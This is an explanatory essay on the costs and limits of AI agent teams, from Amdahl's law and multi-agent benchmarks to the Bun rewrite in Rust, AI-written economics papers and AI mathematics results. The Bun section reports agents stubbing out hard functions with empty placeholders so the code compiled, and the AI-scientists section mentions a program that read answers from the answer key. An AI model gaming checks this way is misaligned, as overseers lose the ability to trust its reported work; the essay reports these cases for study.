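Suppose a job takes one agent 100 hours, including 10 hours of planning and final assembly that can't be divided among agents. If 64 agents share the other 90 hours of work, the job takes 10 + 1.4 = 11.4 hours, which is 8.8 times faster. Even a million agents would need at least 10 hours, whereas an agent that works twice as fast would also halve the time spent on planning and assembly. Bostrom's speed and collective forms of superintelligence differ in this way.

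The law describes the best case because it leaves out the time agents spend coordinating. If every agent has to keep in touch with every other, five agents have ten links to maintain and 64 agents have 2,016. A coordinator reduces this to one link per agent, but everything then has to pass through the coordinator, which adds to the sequential share of the work. Working in a team also loses information, because each agent knows only what the others chose to pass on about their work, whereas an agent working alone has the whole history of the job.

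Mistakes also build up along a chain of agents, as they do when one model works through a problem with many steps. If 20 agents each build on the previous one's work, and each has a 5 per cent chance of making a mistake that ruins the result, the result is right only 36 per cent of the time (0.95^20). If a check after every step catches four out of five of these mistakes and the agent then corrects them, that rises to 82 per cent.

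### One agent against a team

Many reports of successful teams compare them with a single agent that had a far smaller computing budget. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) gave the single agent and the teams the same tools, instructions and total computing budget, so each member of a larger team had fewer steps. They compared the single agent with four kinds of team. In one, the agents worked separately and an extra step joined their outputs. In the others, the agents debated as equals, worked under an orchestrator that assigned and checked their tasks, or did both. They tested 260 configurations across nine models and six sets of tasks.

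The effect of a team depended heavily on the kind of work:

| Tasks | Change in success with a team, relative to one agent |
|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +57% to +81% |
| Finding information on the web | −35% to +9% |
| Common office tasks | −11% to +6% |
| Fixing issues in software projects | −15% to −2% |
| Working at a command line | −19% (orchestrator) to +2% (separate agents) |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | −70% to −39% |

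These are relative changes. In financial analysis, the best team succeeded on 63.1 per cent of the tasks and the single agent on 34.9 per cent.

The agents' logs contain a plausible explanation. A single agent researching a merger searched the news and then the company filings, one search at a time, and covered too little. A team could follow several lines of research at once. In Minecraft, a single agent could make a wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, moving the materials and crafting the item. A team assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third. Only the crafting needed its own agent, and the team used up its budget on messages about the other two steps.

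Kim and colleagues report that separate agents amplified errors 17.2-fold and that teams with an orchestrator amplified them 4.4-fold. These figures are estimates, based on the logs, of how much extra work coordination failures caused, not failure rates. The teams' failure rates were about 1.1 to 1.3 times the single agent's.

Teams also tended to improve results where a single agent succeeded less than about 45 per cent of the time, and to worsen them where it succeeded more often. If this held generally, teamwork would be most useful for the weak systems that depend on volume. But it is a rule of thumb. The statistical effect behind it did not hold up in a stricter analysis by the same researchers, and a later test in customer service found no sign of the benefit.

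That test, reported in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (Yang and Shi, 2026), used about 7,950 simulated conversations with airline, retail and telecom customers. It compared a single agent with a team made from the same model, in which an orchestrator talked to the customer, another agent used the database and a third advised on company policy. A cap limited how much text the team could generate in each conversation. The team did worse than the single agent in 12 of the 13 comparisons that met basic validity checks, and tied in the other. In the main analysis, it lost by an average of 28 percentage points. The 45 per cent rule predicted that the team would win in two of the cases, but the team lost those by 13 and 22 points. Without the cap, the team at best matched the single agent, while generating 5.5 times as much text.

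Poor design caused part of this failure. The orchestrator planned without seeing the descriptions of the database tools, and about three quarters of its orders to change the database did not go through exactly as written. Yang and Shi had prepared a fix but did not run the full experiment with it. Their result therefore counts more against this team of agents than against such teams in general, although a company that puts a few agents together without much testing may well end up with something similar.

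Other comparisons that control for computing also tend to favour the single agent. Yang and Shi cite one in which it was the best or joint best at every budget except the smallest, and another in which automatically designed teams mostly did worse than a simple vote among five answers, despite costing up to ten times as much. A review, *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), cites work in which teams did worse than their own best member. According to the theory in *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026), an operator should compare the gain from spending a fixed budget on making one agent stronger with the gain from spending it on more agents. The case for a team is harder to make when a model keeps improving as it thinks for longer.

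Extra agents are more useful when a task has parts that they can finish separately. *WybeCoder* (2026) tested agents on programming tasks that require a proof that the code meets its specification. A team of agents divided each task into smaller goals and shared its progress. Giving one such team more computing worked better than running two separate copies of it, up to a budget of about 1,200 model calls. For agents that worked through the task in sequence, the same was true only up to about 22 calls.

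### A society of 936 agents

Controlled comparisons usually involve a handful of agents. The largest experiment with a research community of agents is *A Society of AI Scientists*, which Rehaan Ahmad, Samuel Schmidgall and 41 co-authors published in November 2026. Maier (2026) describes it in detail in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*. Over twelve weeks, 936 agents from 35 real laboratories wrote 936 studies with code and data. The laboratories' human operators chose the topics, hardware and budgets but were not supposed to write code or edit papers. The agents shared a server for their papers, exchanged about 9,500 messages and reviewed one another's work. Most of their experiments were on small language models, so other agents could check the results by running the code.

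The researchers then asked two Gemini models to compare 202 of the agents' studies with similar papers by people, without telling them who had written which. On a ten-point scale, the agents' work scored 2.01 points higher for rigour and 2.08 points higher for not claiming too much. It scored 0.39 points lower for novelty and 0.30 points lower for significance. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026) described the agents' research as more rigorous but with far fewer new concepts.

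The claim about rigour needs qualifying. According to Maier, the agents' overall advantage came entirely from the first laboratory, which ran a structured process for replicating results. Papers from the other 34 laboratories did not differ significantly from the human ones. So how the work was organised seems to have mattered more than the number of agents. Also, the judges were language models that read only the text. When the study tested 21 text-only judging set-ups on papers with scrambled words, all of them failed.

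The evidence on novelty is stronger, because it includes a direct count. The agents' most popular topic was continual learning, teaching a model new things without making it forget old ones. The researchers compared 125 of the agents' studies on this topic with 166 papers accepted by leading conferences. Ninety per cent of the human papers contained a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, metric or problem, compared with 20 per cent of the agents' studies. A fix that beat the best existing method appeared in 76 per cent of the human papers and 11 per cent of the agents' studies. The human papers had passed conference selection and the agents' studies had not, so the true difference is probably smaller, but selection alone is unlikely to explain gaps this large.

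Adding agents did not widen the search. In controlled trials, agents that could see one another's scores crowded around an early leader instead of exploring. Because many of them ran on the same family of models, they also tended to miss the same problems when they reviewed papers. Referees who read only the text found the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts, but raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions. When the referees were not available, an agent editor read the code behind three submissions and within 15 minutes found a serious problem in each, including a program that looked up its answers in the answer key.

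Agents also turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the original data. The criticisms the referees had called major overturned the main conclusion in 77 of 156 cases, and the minor ones in 24 of 120. The referees' opinions were therefore a useful guide to what to check, but the agents had to run the code to find out whether a criticism changed the conclusion.

### Bun in eleven days

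Rewriting a program in another programming language is close to the ideal job for a large team of agents, because the old program shows what the new one should do. Bun, a widely used tool for running and building JavaScript software, consisted of 535,496 lines in the language Zig and had recurring crashes and memory leaks. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Bun's creator used an early version of Claude Fable 5 to move it in 11 days to Rust, a language whose compiler rejects many such errors. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns both Bun and the model. He estimated that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year.

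At the busiest times, about 64 copies of Claude worked at once, in groups of four. In each group, one copy wrote the code, two reviewed it for mistakes and one made the corrections. The reviewers saw only the changes, not the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume the changes were wrong.

The job could be split among many agents because of several things that existed before they started. The old program had 1,448 files, and an agent could translate one without waiting for the rest. Sumner and Claude had spent about three hours working out how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and Claude had turned the discussion into a written guide. Another document listed how long each piece of data should stay in memory. With these documents, agents could make matching choices without communicating. Most importantly, Bun's developers had written its tests in a third language, TypeScript, so the same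 tests could check the new version. One platform had 60,624 tests, with nearly 1.4 million individual checks.

Coordination was still a problem. Two minutes into the full translation, agents began to undo one another's work, because they shared a folder and each used commands that affected all of it. Sumner banned those commands and divided the agents among four copies of the project. The agents also had to untangle parts of the code that depended on one another in a circle, which left no part they could finish first. After that, a program grouped the roughly 16,000 errors reported by the Rust compiler by package and file, so that each agent had its own list.

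The project's log illustrates Amdahl's law. The agents added about 758,000 lines in nine hours on 4 May, but none of the program ran at that point. They spent most of the remaining time getting it to compile, then to start, then to pass the tests on six platforms. The agents divided the work within each stage, but most of that work had to wait until the previous stage was nearly done, so doubling the number of agents would not have halved the 11 days.

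A person also had to watch over the checks. When Sumner told the agents to make everything compile, some replaced the difficult functions with empty placeholders, which compiled. He changed the reviewers' instructions, and the agents stopped within hours. Before merging the code, he also confirmed that the tests were running and that the agents had not skipped any.

The new version passed every test on all six platforms and went into use. Sumner wrote that Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, had included it since June. An outside developer, Willison (2026), found the version number of the unreleased new Bun in his own copy of Claude Code.

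The rewrite also introduced 19 known bugs, which the team later fixed. Most came from code that looks almost the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. In one case, a line that checked for errors also did some necessary work. Zig ran the line every time, but Rust removed it only from the finished product, so the bug never appeared in the versions developers use for testing. The agents that reviewed the code were copies of the same model that wrote it, and neither they nor the tests caught these bugs.

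## What each usable result costs once it has been checked

Sumner's agents could test most of their work at almost no cost because Bun's developers had already written the tests. Few jobs have such good tests, so somebody usually has to read the output, and an hour of that person's time can cost far more than the computing that produced it.

The AI system in the invented example succeeds in 2 per cent of its attempts, or once in every 50 on average. No employer could afford a person with that record, but the system's owner may be able to afford the system because each attempt is cheap and quick, and copies of the model can make all 50 at once. If an attempt costs $1 and takes ten minutes, trying 50 problems at once costs $50 and still takes ten minutes. The owner can expect one of the answers to be right, but finding out which one costs extra.

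### Falling prices

The first cost is falling quickly. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. They used five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess, and worked out the cheapest way to reach a given score at different dates over three years. The cost fell by about 47 per cent a quarter, which leaves roughly a thirteenth of it after a year.

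In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 75 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a science benchmark, at about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, the company's GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 a question, about 725 times less.

Costs fell 16- to 19-fold a year on mathematics but 7- to 10-fold on games. The fall was fastest when a score was new, at 75-fold a year, and slowed to 4.7-fold two years later, perhaps because AI companies can charge extra for a new ability until competitors catch up. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found a slower fall of 5- to 10-fold a year, and cites another analysis with rates of 24.5-fold on one mathematics benchmark and 3.23-fold on another. Even at 5-fold a year, an attempt that costs $1 today would cost less than a cent in three years.

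All these figures are for a fixed level of performance. An operator who always switches to the newest model may pay as much as before but get better answers. The figures also cover only the machine's share of the job. A reader of Roodman and Bye's article commented that finished work also needs retries, a checker and someone to sign it off, and that its total cost probably falls much more slowly.

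### How much labour the chips could supply

Low prices help little if there are too few chips to run the models. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimated how many agents the chips made through 2027 could run. They calculated the number of chips from projected shipments, between 2025 and 2027, of high-bandwidth memory, the component that limits AI chip production. They then multiplied that number by how many agents one chip can run at once. According to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, the result was 33 to 171 million agents using frontier models.

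An agent running nonstop works 168 hours a week, as many as 4.2 people working 40 hours each. The agents could therefore work as many hours as about 140 to 700 million full-time employees, compared with roughly 100 million knowledge workers in the United States. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a more efficient model, the same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents, enough to match the hours of 8 billion full-time employees.

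This would require all the memory to end up in working data centres and all the chips to run agents day and night. Li and Bye warn that construction delays could hold back some of the chips. In a separate calculation, they assumed that only a fifth of the computing would serve paying customers. Applying that share here leaves the equivalent of 28 to 140 million workers' hours. But capacity is growing fast. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li found that the capacity to run agents grew much faster than raw computing capacity, which grew 2.6-fold.

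The estimate also counts the hours agents work, regardless of how much they get done. Agents can work much faster than people, but the quality of their work varies. Epoch AI's earlier calculation, *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, covered only tasks AI could already perform and treated how close AI is to fully replacing a worker as a separate question.

People also have to give the agents work and deal with what they produce. *The Agent Workforce Kit* (Dominguez, 2026) reports on Anthropic's study of its own staff. By August, the agents that employees directed were working six hours for every hour the employees worked. In interactive sessions, agents were idle 80 per cent of the time, waiting for a person to answer. The chips can serve other users in the meantime, but keeping them busy takes more people. At six hours to one, directing 140 to 700 million workers' worth of agents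 would occupy between 23 and 117 million people full time. Anthropic is an unusual company and the ratio will probably rise, but it would have to rise a long way before people's time stopped mattering.

Customers who cannot check more output have little reason to buy it, and Li and Bye are themselves unsure that there will be enough demand. At current prices, a fifth of the computing would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year, whereas the leading developers' revenue would reach about $1 trillion by the end of 2027 if it kept growing fivefold a year.

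### The cost of a good result

Let c be the cost of an attempt, r the cost of reviewing it and p the share of attempts that succeed. On average the owner has to make and review 1/p attempts for each good one, so:

cost per good result = (c + r) / p

This holds if the reviewer checks every attempt and never makes a mistake. For the system that costs $1 per attempt (c) and succeeds 2 per cent of the time (p), a good result costs $51 / 0.02 = $2,550 if an expert reviews each attempt for $50, and $1.10 / 0.02 = $55 if a program does it for 10 cents. The system is equally weak in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the price of a review.

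Suppose a person delivers a good result for $1,000. The expert in the invented example, who is right 80 per cent of the time, would do so if each attempt cost $750 and each review $50, since $800 / 0.8 = $1,000. A good result from the AI system then costs about two and a half times as much as the person's if each review of the system's work costs $50, and about one-eighteenth as much if each review costs 10 cents. The two cost the same if each review of the system's work costs $19.

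Cheaper computing doesn't do much about this. After a 13-fold fall in price, an attempt costs about 8 cents. With 10-cent reviews, the cost per good result drops from $55 to about $9. With $50 reviews, it drops from $2,550 to $2,504. A higher success rate helps in both cases:

| Share of attempts that succeed | Cost per good result, $50 review | Cost per good result, $0.10 review |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | $2,550 | $55 |
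| 10% | $510 | $11 |
| 50% | $102 | $2.20 |

If each review costs $50, a usable result costs less from the system than from the person once the system's success rate passes 5.1 per cent. So a better model saves far more than a cheaper one when people do the reviewing.

The owner can also combine the two kinds of review. Suppose the 10-cent program checks every answer first, accepting all the right ones and 1 per cent of the wrong ones, and the expert reads only the answers it accepts. The expert then reads about 1.5 answers for each right one instead of 50, and the total cost per right answer is about $130. Even a poor program that accepts 10 per cent of the wrong answers helps, since the expert reads 5.9 answers for each right one and the total is $350. The system stays cheaper than the person until the program accepts about 37 per cent of the wrong answers.

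This result is surprisingly favorable to weak systems, and it is probably the best argument for them outside fields with perfect checkers. It depends on the expert catching the wrong answers that the program accepts. Without the expert, those answers would go straight to the customer, as they did in Stroebl and colleagues' experiments. It also depends on an expert being able to judge an answer for $50, but some kinds of work take nearly as long to check as to do.

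### A thousand economics papers

The economist David Yanagizawa-Drott and the Social Catalyst Lab at the University of Zurich launched Project APE (Autonomous Policy Evaluation) to write economics papers without human help. It is a hard test of this arithmetic because research papers are slow to check. *An end to end AI pipeline for policy evaluation papers* (2026) observes that nobody ever rigorously evaluates the vast majority of policies around the world. If the alternative is no study, even a mediocre one might be useful, provided readers can trust it.

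The Social Catalyst Lab's *Project APE* describes a system in which Claude Code comes up with research questions, fetches real data from public sources, writes and runs the statistical code, and drafts the paper. Eleven models from seven providers rank the ideas, audit the code and review the drafts, which Claude Code then revises. No model evaluates its own work. *HLER* (2026), which proposes keeping a person involved in such research, warns that full automation risks made-up hypotheses and leaves few checks on whether a study is feasible.

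Each paper then enters a tournament against other papers, including published research. A language model compares two papers at a time without being told which of them AI wrote, and the organisers swap the order of each pair because models can be biased towards the paper that comes first. *The Ideation Bottleneck* (2026) lists the criteria as novelty, policy relevance, scope, quality of execution and identification strategy, which is the method a study uses to separate cause from coincidence. A rating system called TrueSkill uses the results to rank the papers. It represents each paper's quality as a bell curve, centred on the best estimate and wider when that estimate is less certain. A win moves the curve up, a loss moves it down, and the curve narrows with more comparisons.

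The judge was Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, a small, cheap model, so the tournament can rank hundreds of papers for very little money. But a high rank only means that the judge rated a paper above its rivals. Checking whether the paper's conclusions are right costs more.

Yanagizawa-Drott and his colleague Olaf Willner ran an AI verifier on 1,000 of the papers. It found errors in every paper and at least one severe error in 842 of them. Some of the severe errors invalidated the headline result. The Economist reported these results in November 2026, and Cowen (2026) quotes the article in *AIs vs. humans in economics papers*.

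If the verifier was right, 158 of the 1,000 papers, or about one in six, had no severe error, though they weren't necessarily worth reading. Suppose an economist charged $500 to establish whether a paper had a severe error. Reviewing all 1,000 would cost $500,000, or about $3,200 for each paper without one, even if the AI had written them for free.

### How published papers compare

The Economist also worked with Refine, a company that checks research, to get a human baseline. Refine randomly selected 100 papers that the five leading economics journals had accepted in the first nine months of 2026. It examined them with several frontier models, and a human reviewer then looked over the serious errors. The check flagged 4,158 issues, about 42 per paper, most of them minor. One paper in ten had at least one grave error.

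Severe errors appeared in 84 per cent of the AI papers, against about 10 per cent of the published ones. The Economist cautions that the two exercises are not directly comparable, and several differences support this. The checkers were different and may not have defined a severe error in the same way. A human reviewer could dismiss false alarms about the published papers, while an AI verifier judged the APE papers. The published papers had also passed peer review, which selects papers and corrects their mistakes. A fairer comparison would set APE's papers against economists' first drafts, or its few best papers against the published ones. The finding that no APE paper was free of errors is the least informative, since a check that finds 42 issues in the average published paper would probably find something in almost any paper.

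The quality of AI checkers adds to the uncertainty. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran frontier models and two commercial review tools on them. The best system caught 71 and the worst 30. Together they caught 93, and Refine's tool found the most errors that no other system caught. The seven that all of them missed were places where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. Combining systems works better here than it does for a panel that votes, because only one system has to notice an error. But it also combines their false alarms, which Litvak didn't measure.

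Missed errors alone are unlikely to explain the eightfold difference between the two sets of papers. False alarms and the journals' selection of papers might explain a good part of it. The safest reading is that APE's raw output is much less reliable than what top journals print, though the exact margin is unknown.

The human baseline also changes with the definition of an error. Matthew Schwartz, Isaiah Andrews and Jesse Shapiro had a language model rerun the calculations behind 4,452 published articles from five economics journals, using their accompanying data and code. In an abstract that Cowen (2026) quotes in *Merging LLMs and economics research*, they report that it flagged discrepancies in 3,460 articles or their appendices, or 78 per cent. A discrepancy can be far less serious than a grave error, but readers had rarely been able to check thousands of papers for either. In 496 of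 the articles, the model also sped up a calculation more than tenfold without losing accuracy. AI lowers r as well as c, at least for the parts of a review that consist of rerunning code.

Other parts of checking are harder to automate. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) examined papers by nine AI research agents and found that most of the unsupported numbers were real results attached to the wrong experiment, metric or run. A program that only looks for each number in the agent's files will accept nearly all of these misattributed numbers. A program that traces each number to its source rarely certifies a wrong claim, but it fails to certify many traceable claims, so a person still has to check those. Verdicts also varied between AI judges, and on a sample of the papers, a second judge passed twice as many as the first.

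In *Can AI Refute Economic Theory?* (2026), Alexis Akira Toda of Emory University asked three models to check the key results of economics papers containing mistakes that he had helped to correct or point out. Because he knew the mistakes, he could challenge the models when they went wrong, which most users could not do. The Economist quotes his conclusion that AI makes it cheaper to check a suspected flaw but does not yet reliably replace "the human judgment that locates the flaw in the first place". The models he used, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 Pro, are no longer the strongest.

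Newer models seem to account for a smaller share of the errors. The Economist describes an experiment by Benjamin Kohler of ETH Zürich and colleagues, in which AI tried to reproduce 48 social-science papers from the raw data and a description of the method. Where the results differed, the error was in the AI's work about as often as in the original paper. With better models, the error was more often in the original paper.

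Reviewers also have to judge whether a correct paper is worth anything, and APE falls furthest behind on this. *The Ideation Bottleneck* compared 912 APE papers with 41 published ones, and according to The Economist, the gap lay much more in the ideas than in the execution. A study by Michele Zampa of the Geneva Graduate Institute found that AI papers did better in fields with plenty of earlier research than in sparse ones, while human papers did equally well in both. If that holds up, AI papers are weakest on the neglected questions APE was meant to address. Both studies relied on AI judges, which may be biased.

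### When someone else pays for the review

So far, one owner has paid for both producing and checking the work. In science and in open-source software, the person who submits work usually pays c, and a volunteer reviews it, using time worth r. With c = $1, r = $50 and p = 2 per cent, each success costs the submitter $50 and takes $2,500 worth of reviewers' time. The submitter has good reason to continue, although the total for each success is more than the $1,000 that a person would charge. Terence Tao described the result in The Decoder's *Terence Tao says AI drives idea generation cost to near zero*. He said that people can suddenly generate thousands of theories for one scientific problem, and "now we have to verify them, evaluate them".

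STOC, one of the leading conferences in theoretical computer science, has changed its rules for 2027. It limited each author to five submissions, made submissions public under their authors' names, and required a video in which an author explains the work. Its programme committee wrote in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI had made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors and reviewers may still use AI.

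The video takes the submitter time, the publicity puts their reputation at stake, and the cap limits how much reviewing one person can demand. Submissions still roughly doubled, from about 800 in each of the two previous editions to 1,665 on the public list in November. There might have been even more without the rules, and a cap on each author doesn't limit the number of authors. The count doesn't measure quality, but even if many of the papers are good, the committee has twice as much to read.

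Scientists in other fields report something similar. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain for Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. The scientists said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, and nearly half used it every day. About 41 per cent said that their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25 per cent said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues concluded that as the earlier stages of research get easier, the bottleneck moves to later ones, such as testing and checking. These are scientists' own impressions, and a backlog can grow for other reasons. A longer list of hypotheses can also help a laboratory choose better ones to test.

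curl, an open-source program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices, used to pay rewards to people who reported security flaws. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) that about a fifth of the reports were AI-written nonsense, and that only about 5 per cent of all reports that year described a real vulnerability. Checking each report took three or four people half an hour or more. At that rate the volunteers spent a combined total of at least 30 hours for each real flaw, while a chatbot could produce another plausible report in a minute. Stenberg ended the rewards in January 2026 to remove the incentive to send such reports.

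The reports then improved. By April, Stenberg was describing a flood of security reports with far less nonsense, many of them very good, and he was spending hours a day on them. In the formula, p had risen, and each real flaw took less work to find. Total work had not fallen, because there were more reports and a real flaw takes longer to deal with than a false one. A developer can dismiss an invented bug, but has to understand a real one, then write, test and release a fix.

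## Mathematics in 2025 and 2026, where breadth came before depth

Mathematicians have better tools for checking work than curl's volunteers do. Programs can score proposed solutions to many optimisation problems, and proof assistants can check every step of a formal proof. That made mathematics a promising field for AI systems that were weak but could make many attempts, and their early successes came mostly from the number of attempts they made.

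In January 2025, Tao and Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University began testing AlphaEvolve with two mathematicians from its developer, Google DeepMind. AlphaEvolve uses the language model Gemini to write programs that search for good solutions to a mathematical problem, and it keeps varying the most successful programs. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, the team tried a new problem every day or two and had covered 67 by late May. AlphaEvolve improved slightly on the best known solution to 23, matched it on 36 and fell short on the other eight.

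Gómez-Serrano said that an expert in the right area might have obtained any one of these results in a few months. With AlphaEvolve, the team needed a day or two for each, often in areas where none of them was an expert. AlphaEvolve's advantage was therefore the number of problems it could cover.

AlphaEvolve occasionally produced something deeper. In October 2025, Jordan Ellenberg and several other mathematicians used it to search for pairs of orderings of a deck of cards that made a certain measure of complexity as large as possible. It wrote a program of about 50 lines to produce these pairs, which shrank to about five lines when the number of cards was a power of two. When the mathematicians worked out what the short version was doing, they found high-dimensional cubes inside a structure that their field had studied for 50 years.

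Ernest Ryu, then at the University of California, Los Angeles, guided a model much more closely. He wanted to prove that Yurii Nesterov's 1983 optimisation method always converges on the best value. ChatGPT kept giving him incorrect proofs, but some of the steps before each error were right. Ryu checked the steps and put the correct ones into his next prompt. He proved a simplified version after about 12 hours of work over three days, and the full result a few days later.

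### The Erdős problems

The largest test of breadth used the problems of Paul Erdős, about 1,100 of which are listed on a public website. Tao told Patel in March 2026 that AI had helped solve about 50 of them. Almost all of these had practically no literature. Erdős had mentioned them once or twice, and perhaps a few people had tried them casually. A typical solution combined an obscure technique with another known result.

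For about a month, AI solved some of the problems without human help, but then the solutions stopped. Tao knew of three separate attempts to run leading models on every problem in the collection. These yielded minor observations and existing solutions from older papers, but no new solutions by AI alone.

Fifty out of 1,100 is about 4.5 per cent, more than the 1 or 2 per cent that Tao gave as a tool's success rate on any given problem. The figures are compatible because the 50 include every problem solved by any of many tools, often after long conversations between several people and several models.

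### What announcements leave out

Tao's 1 or 2 per cent came from systematic studies, which count failures as well as successes. Public announcements usually leave the failures out. Suppose people try one tool on 5,000 problems and it solves 2 per cent, while they try another on 50 and it solves 20 per cent. If they announce only successes, the first tool gets 100 announcements and the second gets ten, so the weaker tool looks stronger.

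Quanta Magazine quotes Tao on the "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures". In *Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026), an essay based on his July lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians, Tao writes that companies often don't disclose how many attempts they made, how much people helped, how much computing they used, or whether the answer overlapped with older papers.

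This bias distorts estimates of how good a tool is, but it doesn't make the proofs less correct. An independent project called First Proof avoids the bias by choosing the problems in advance. For each batch, mathematicians from a range of fields contribute ten research-level problems they have solved but whose solutions have never appeared online. In the first batch, in February 2026, entrants had a week to run their models, which solved more than half the problems with varying amounts of human help.

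In the stricter second batch, the organisers tested four AI systems under controlled conditions, using models that were publicly available on 28 May. Experts refereed the solutions for correctness and exposition, and passed those that were essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. Tao reports that seven of the ten problems received a passing solution from at least one system, at a computing cost of tens to hundreds of dollars per problem.

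Seven out of ten is also a coverage figure, combined across four systems, so a mathematician with access to only one of them might have done worse. With only ten problems, the result is statistically consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 35 to 93 per cent. Even 35 per cent is far above the 1 or 2 per cent in the Erdős studies. Better models probably explain some of the difference, and the choice of problems explains some too. People had already solved every First Proof problem, so each was within reach of current methods, while the remaining Erdős problems were ones that both people and earlier models had failed to solve.

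### From obscure problems to famous ones

In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model solved an Erdős problem that many people had worked on. Erdős had conjectured a certain limit on how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart in 1946, and the model found a counterexample. The Decoder reported that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof. According to Quanta Magazine's column *Transformation*, the Fields medallist Tim Gowers said the model had used "highly non-trivial mathematics produced by humans", but thought no human should get credit for the solution itself.

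The next famous problem was whether a smooth fluid flow, as described by the Navier–Stokes equations, can break down. This is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. On 8 September, OpenAI announced an AI-generated proof that a flow can break down when an outside force pushes the fluid, with the fluid's speed becoming infinite in a finite time. De Toffoli and Duede (2026) report in *After Math* that the announcement started a debate over how much people and machines had each contributed.

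In November, Levent Alpöge and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster used AI heavily to prove that the same thing can happen without an outside force. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, noted that their proof followed one of the routes experts had expected. The proof builds an approximate solution numerically and then shows rigorously that there is an exact solution close to it. Their achievement was in carrying out this strategy.

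On 6 October, OpenAI released hundreds of results. Its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says they came from an internal frontier model. Quanta Magazine counted 377 results, while *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counted 372 problems. OpenAI said most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent, as Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*.

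The release still depended partly on volume, because OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. The 372 results represent a success rate of about 9 per cent. OpenAI claimed complete solutions to 63 per cent of the 372, or about 6 per cent of the 4,000, and solutions to special cases for most of the rest. Leech and colleagues estimated very roughly that each result cost $100 to $1,000 in computing. If each failure cost as much, the whole effort cost $400,000 to $4 million, or about $1,100 to $11,000 per result.

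That is cheap for an important theorem, and many of these were important. According to Leech and colleagues, the release covered 90 of the top 500 open problems in mathematics, as ranked by AI. They judged at least three of the results worthy of a Fields Medal. Only 21 per cent were counterexamples, the kind of result that a broad search finds most easily. The rest proved or disproved general statements.

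Four days after the release, 42 per cent of the results had a complete proof in Lean, but nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired another 14. Aaronson wrote in November that several AI results without Lean proofs had needed retraction, but no results with Lean proofs had.

The best evidence of a new idea comes from the October release, in which OpenAI included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture with a Lean version. The conjecture concerns puzzles made of many constraints, each linking two unknowns so that the value of one determines the value of the other. The conjecture is that telling whether one can satisfy nearly all the constraints or almost none of them is NP-hard, so a fast method for doing this would also solve a huge range of other problems that seem intractable. If it is true, even slightly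 beating the standard approximations is NP-hard for many optimisation problems. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson reported that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Bernhard Riemann's hypothesis, put forward in 1859, is that the zeros of a function closely tied to the prime numbers, apart from some well-understood ones, all lie on a single line, called the critical line. Aaronson explains that this would mean the number of primes up to n is close to what we would get if each whole number x had an independent 1/ln(x) chance of being prime, with an error not much larger than √n. AI had already proved that no zero is more than 3/8 away from the line, and Aaronson thought this weaker result had most of the consequences for number theory that the full hypothesis would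 have.

On 20 November 2026, Alpöge released a proof of the full Riemann Hypothesis and of a generalisation. It consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files, without a written paper. Quanta Magazine, as summarised in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), reported that Alpöge spent months guiding Claude as an expert, while most of OpenAI's October results each came from a single prompt. According to the magazine, the proof seems to have required Alpöge's expertise, unlike other recent AI results.

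Alpöge says he directed the work towards combining two ideas from a simpler setting, but that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". In *Initial Thoughts on RH* (2026), the number theorist who blogs as Persiflage was unsure how much to credit to Alpöge's skill with AI and how much to better models and more computing, but suggested that both had played a part.

*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) breaks the argument into three parts. The first, by far the hardest, sets an upper limit on certain sums over the prime numbers, across long ranges of numbers. The second rules out zeros to the right of the critical line by showing that any such zero would push one of these sums above the limit. The third uses symmetry to rule out zeros to the left, since each would have a mirror image to the right. On a first look, Tao thought that the proof used the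 full power of modern work on the Langlands programme, a set of deep connections between number theory and other fields.

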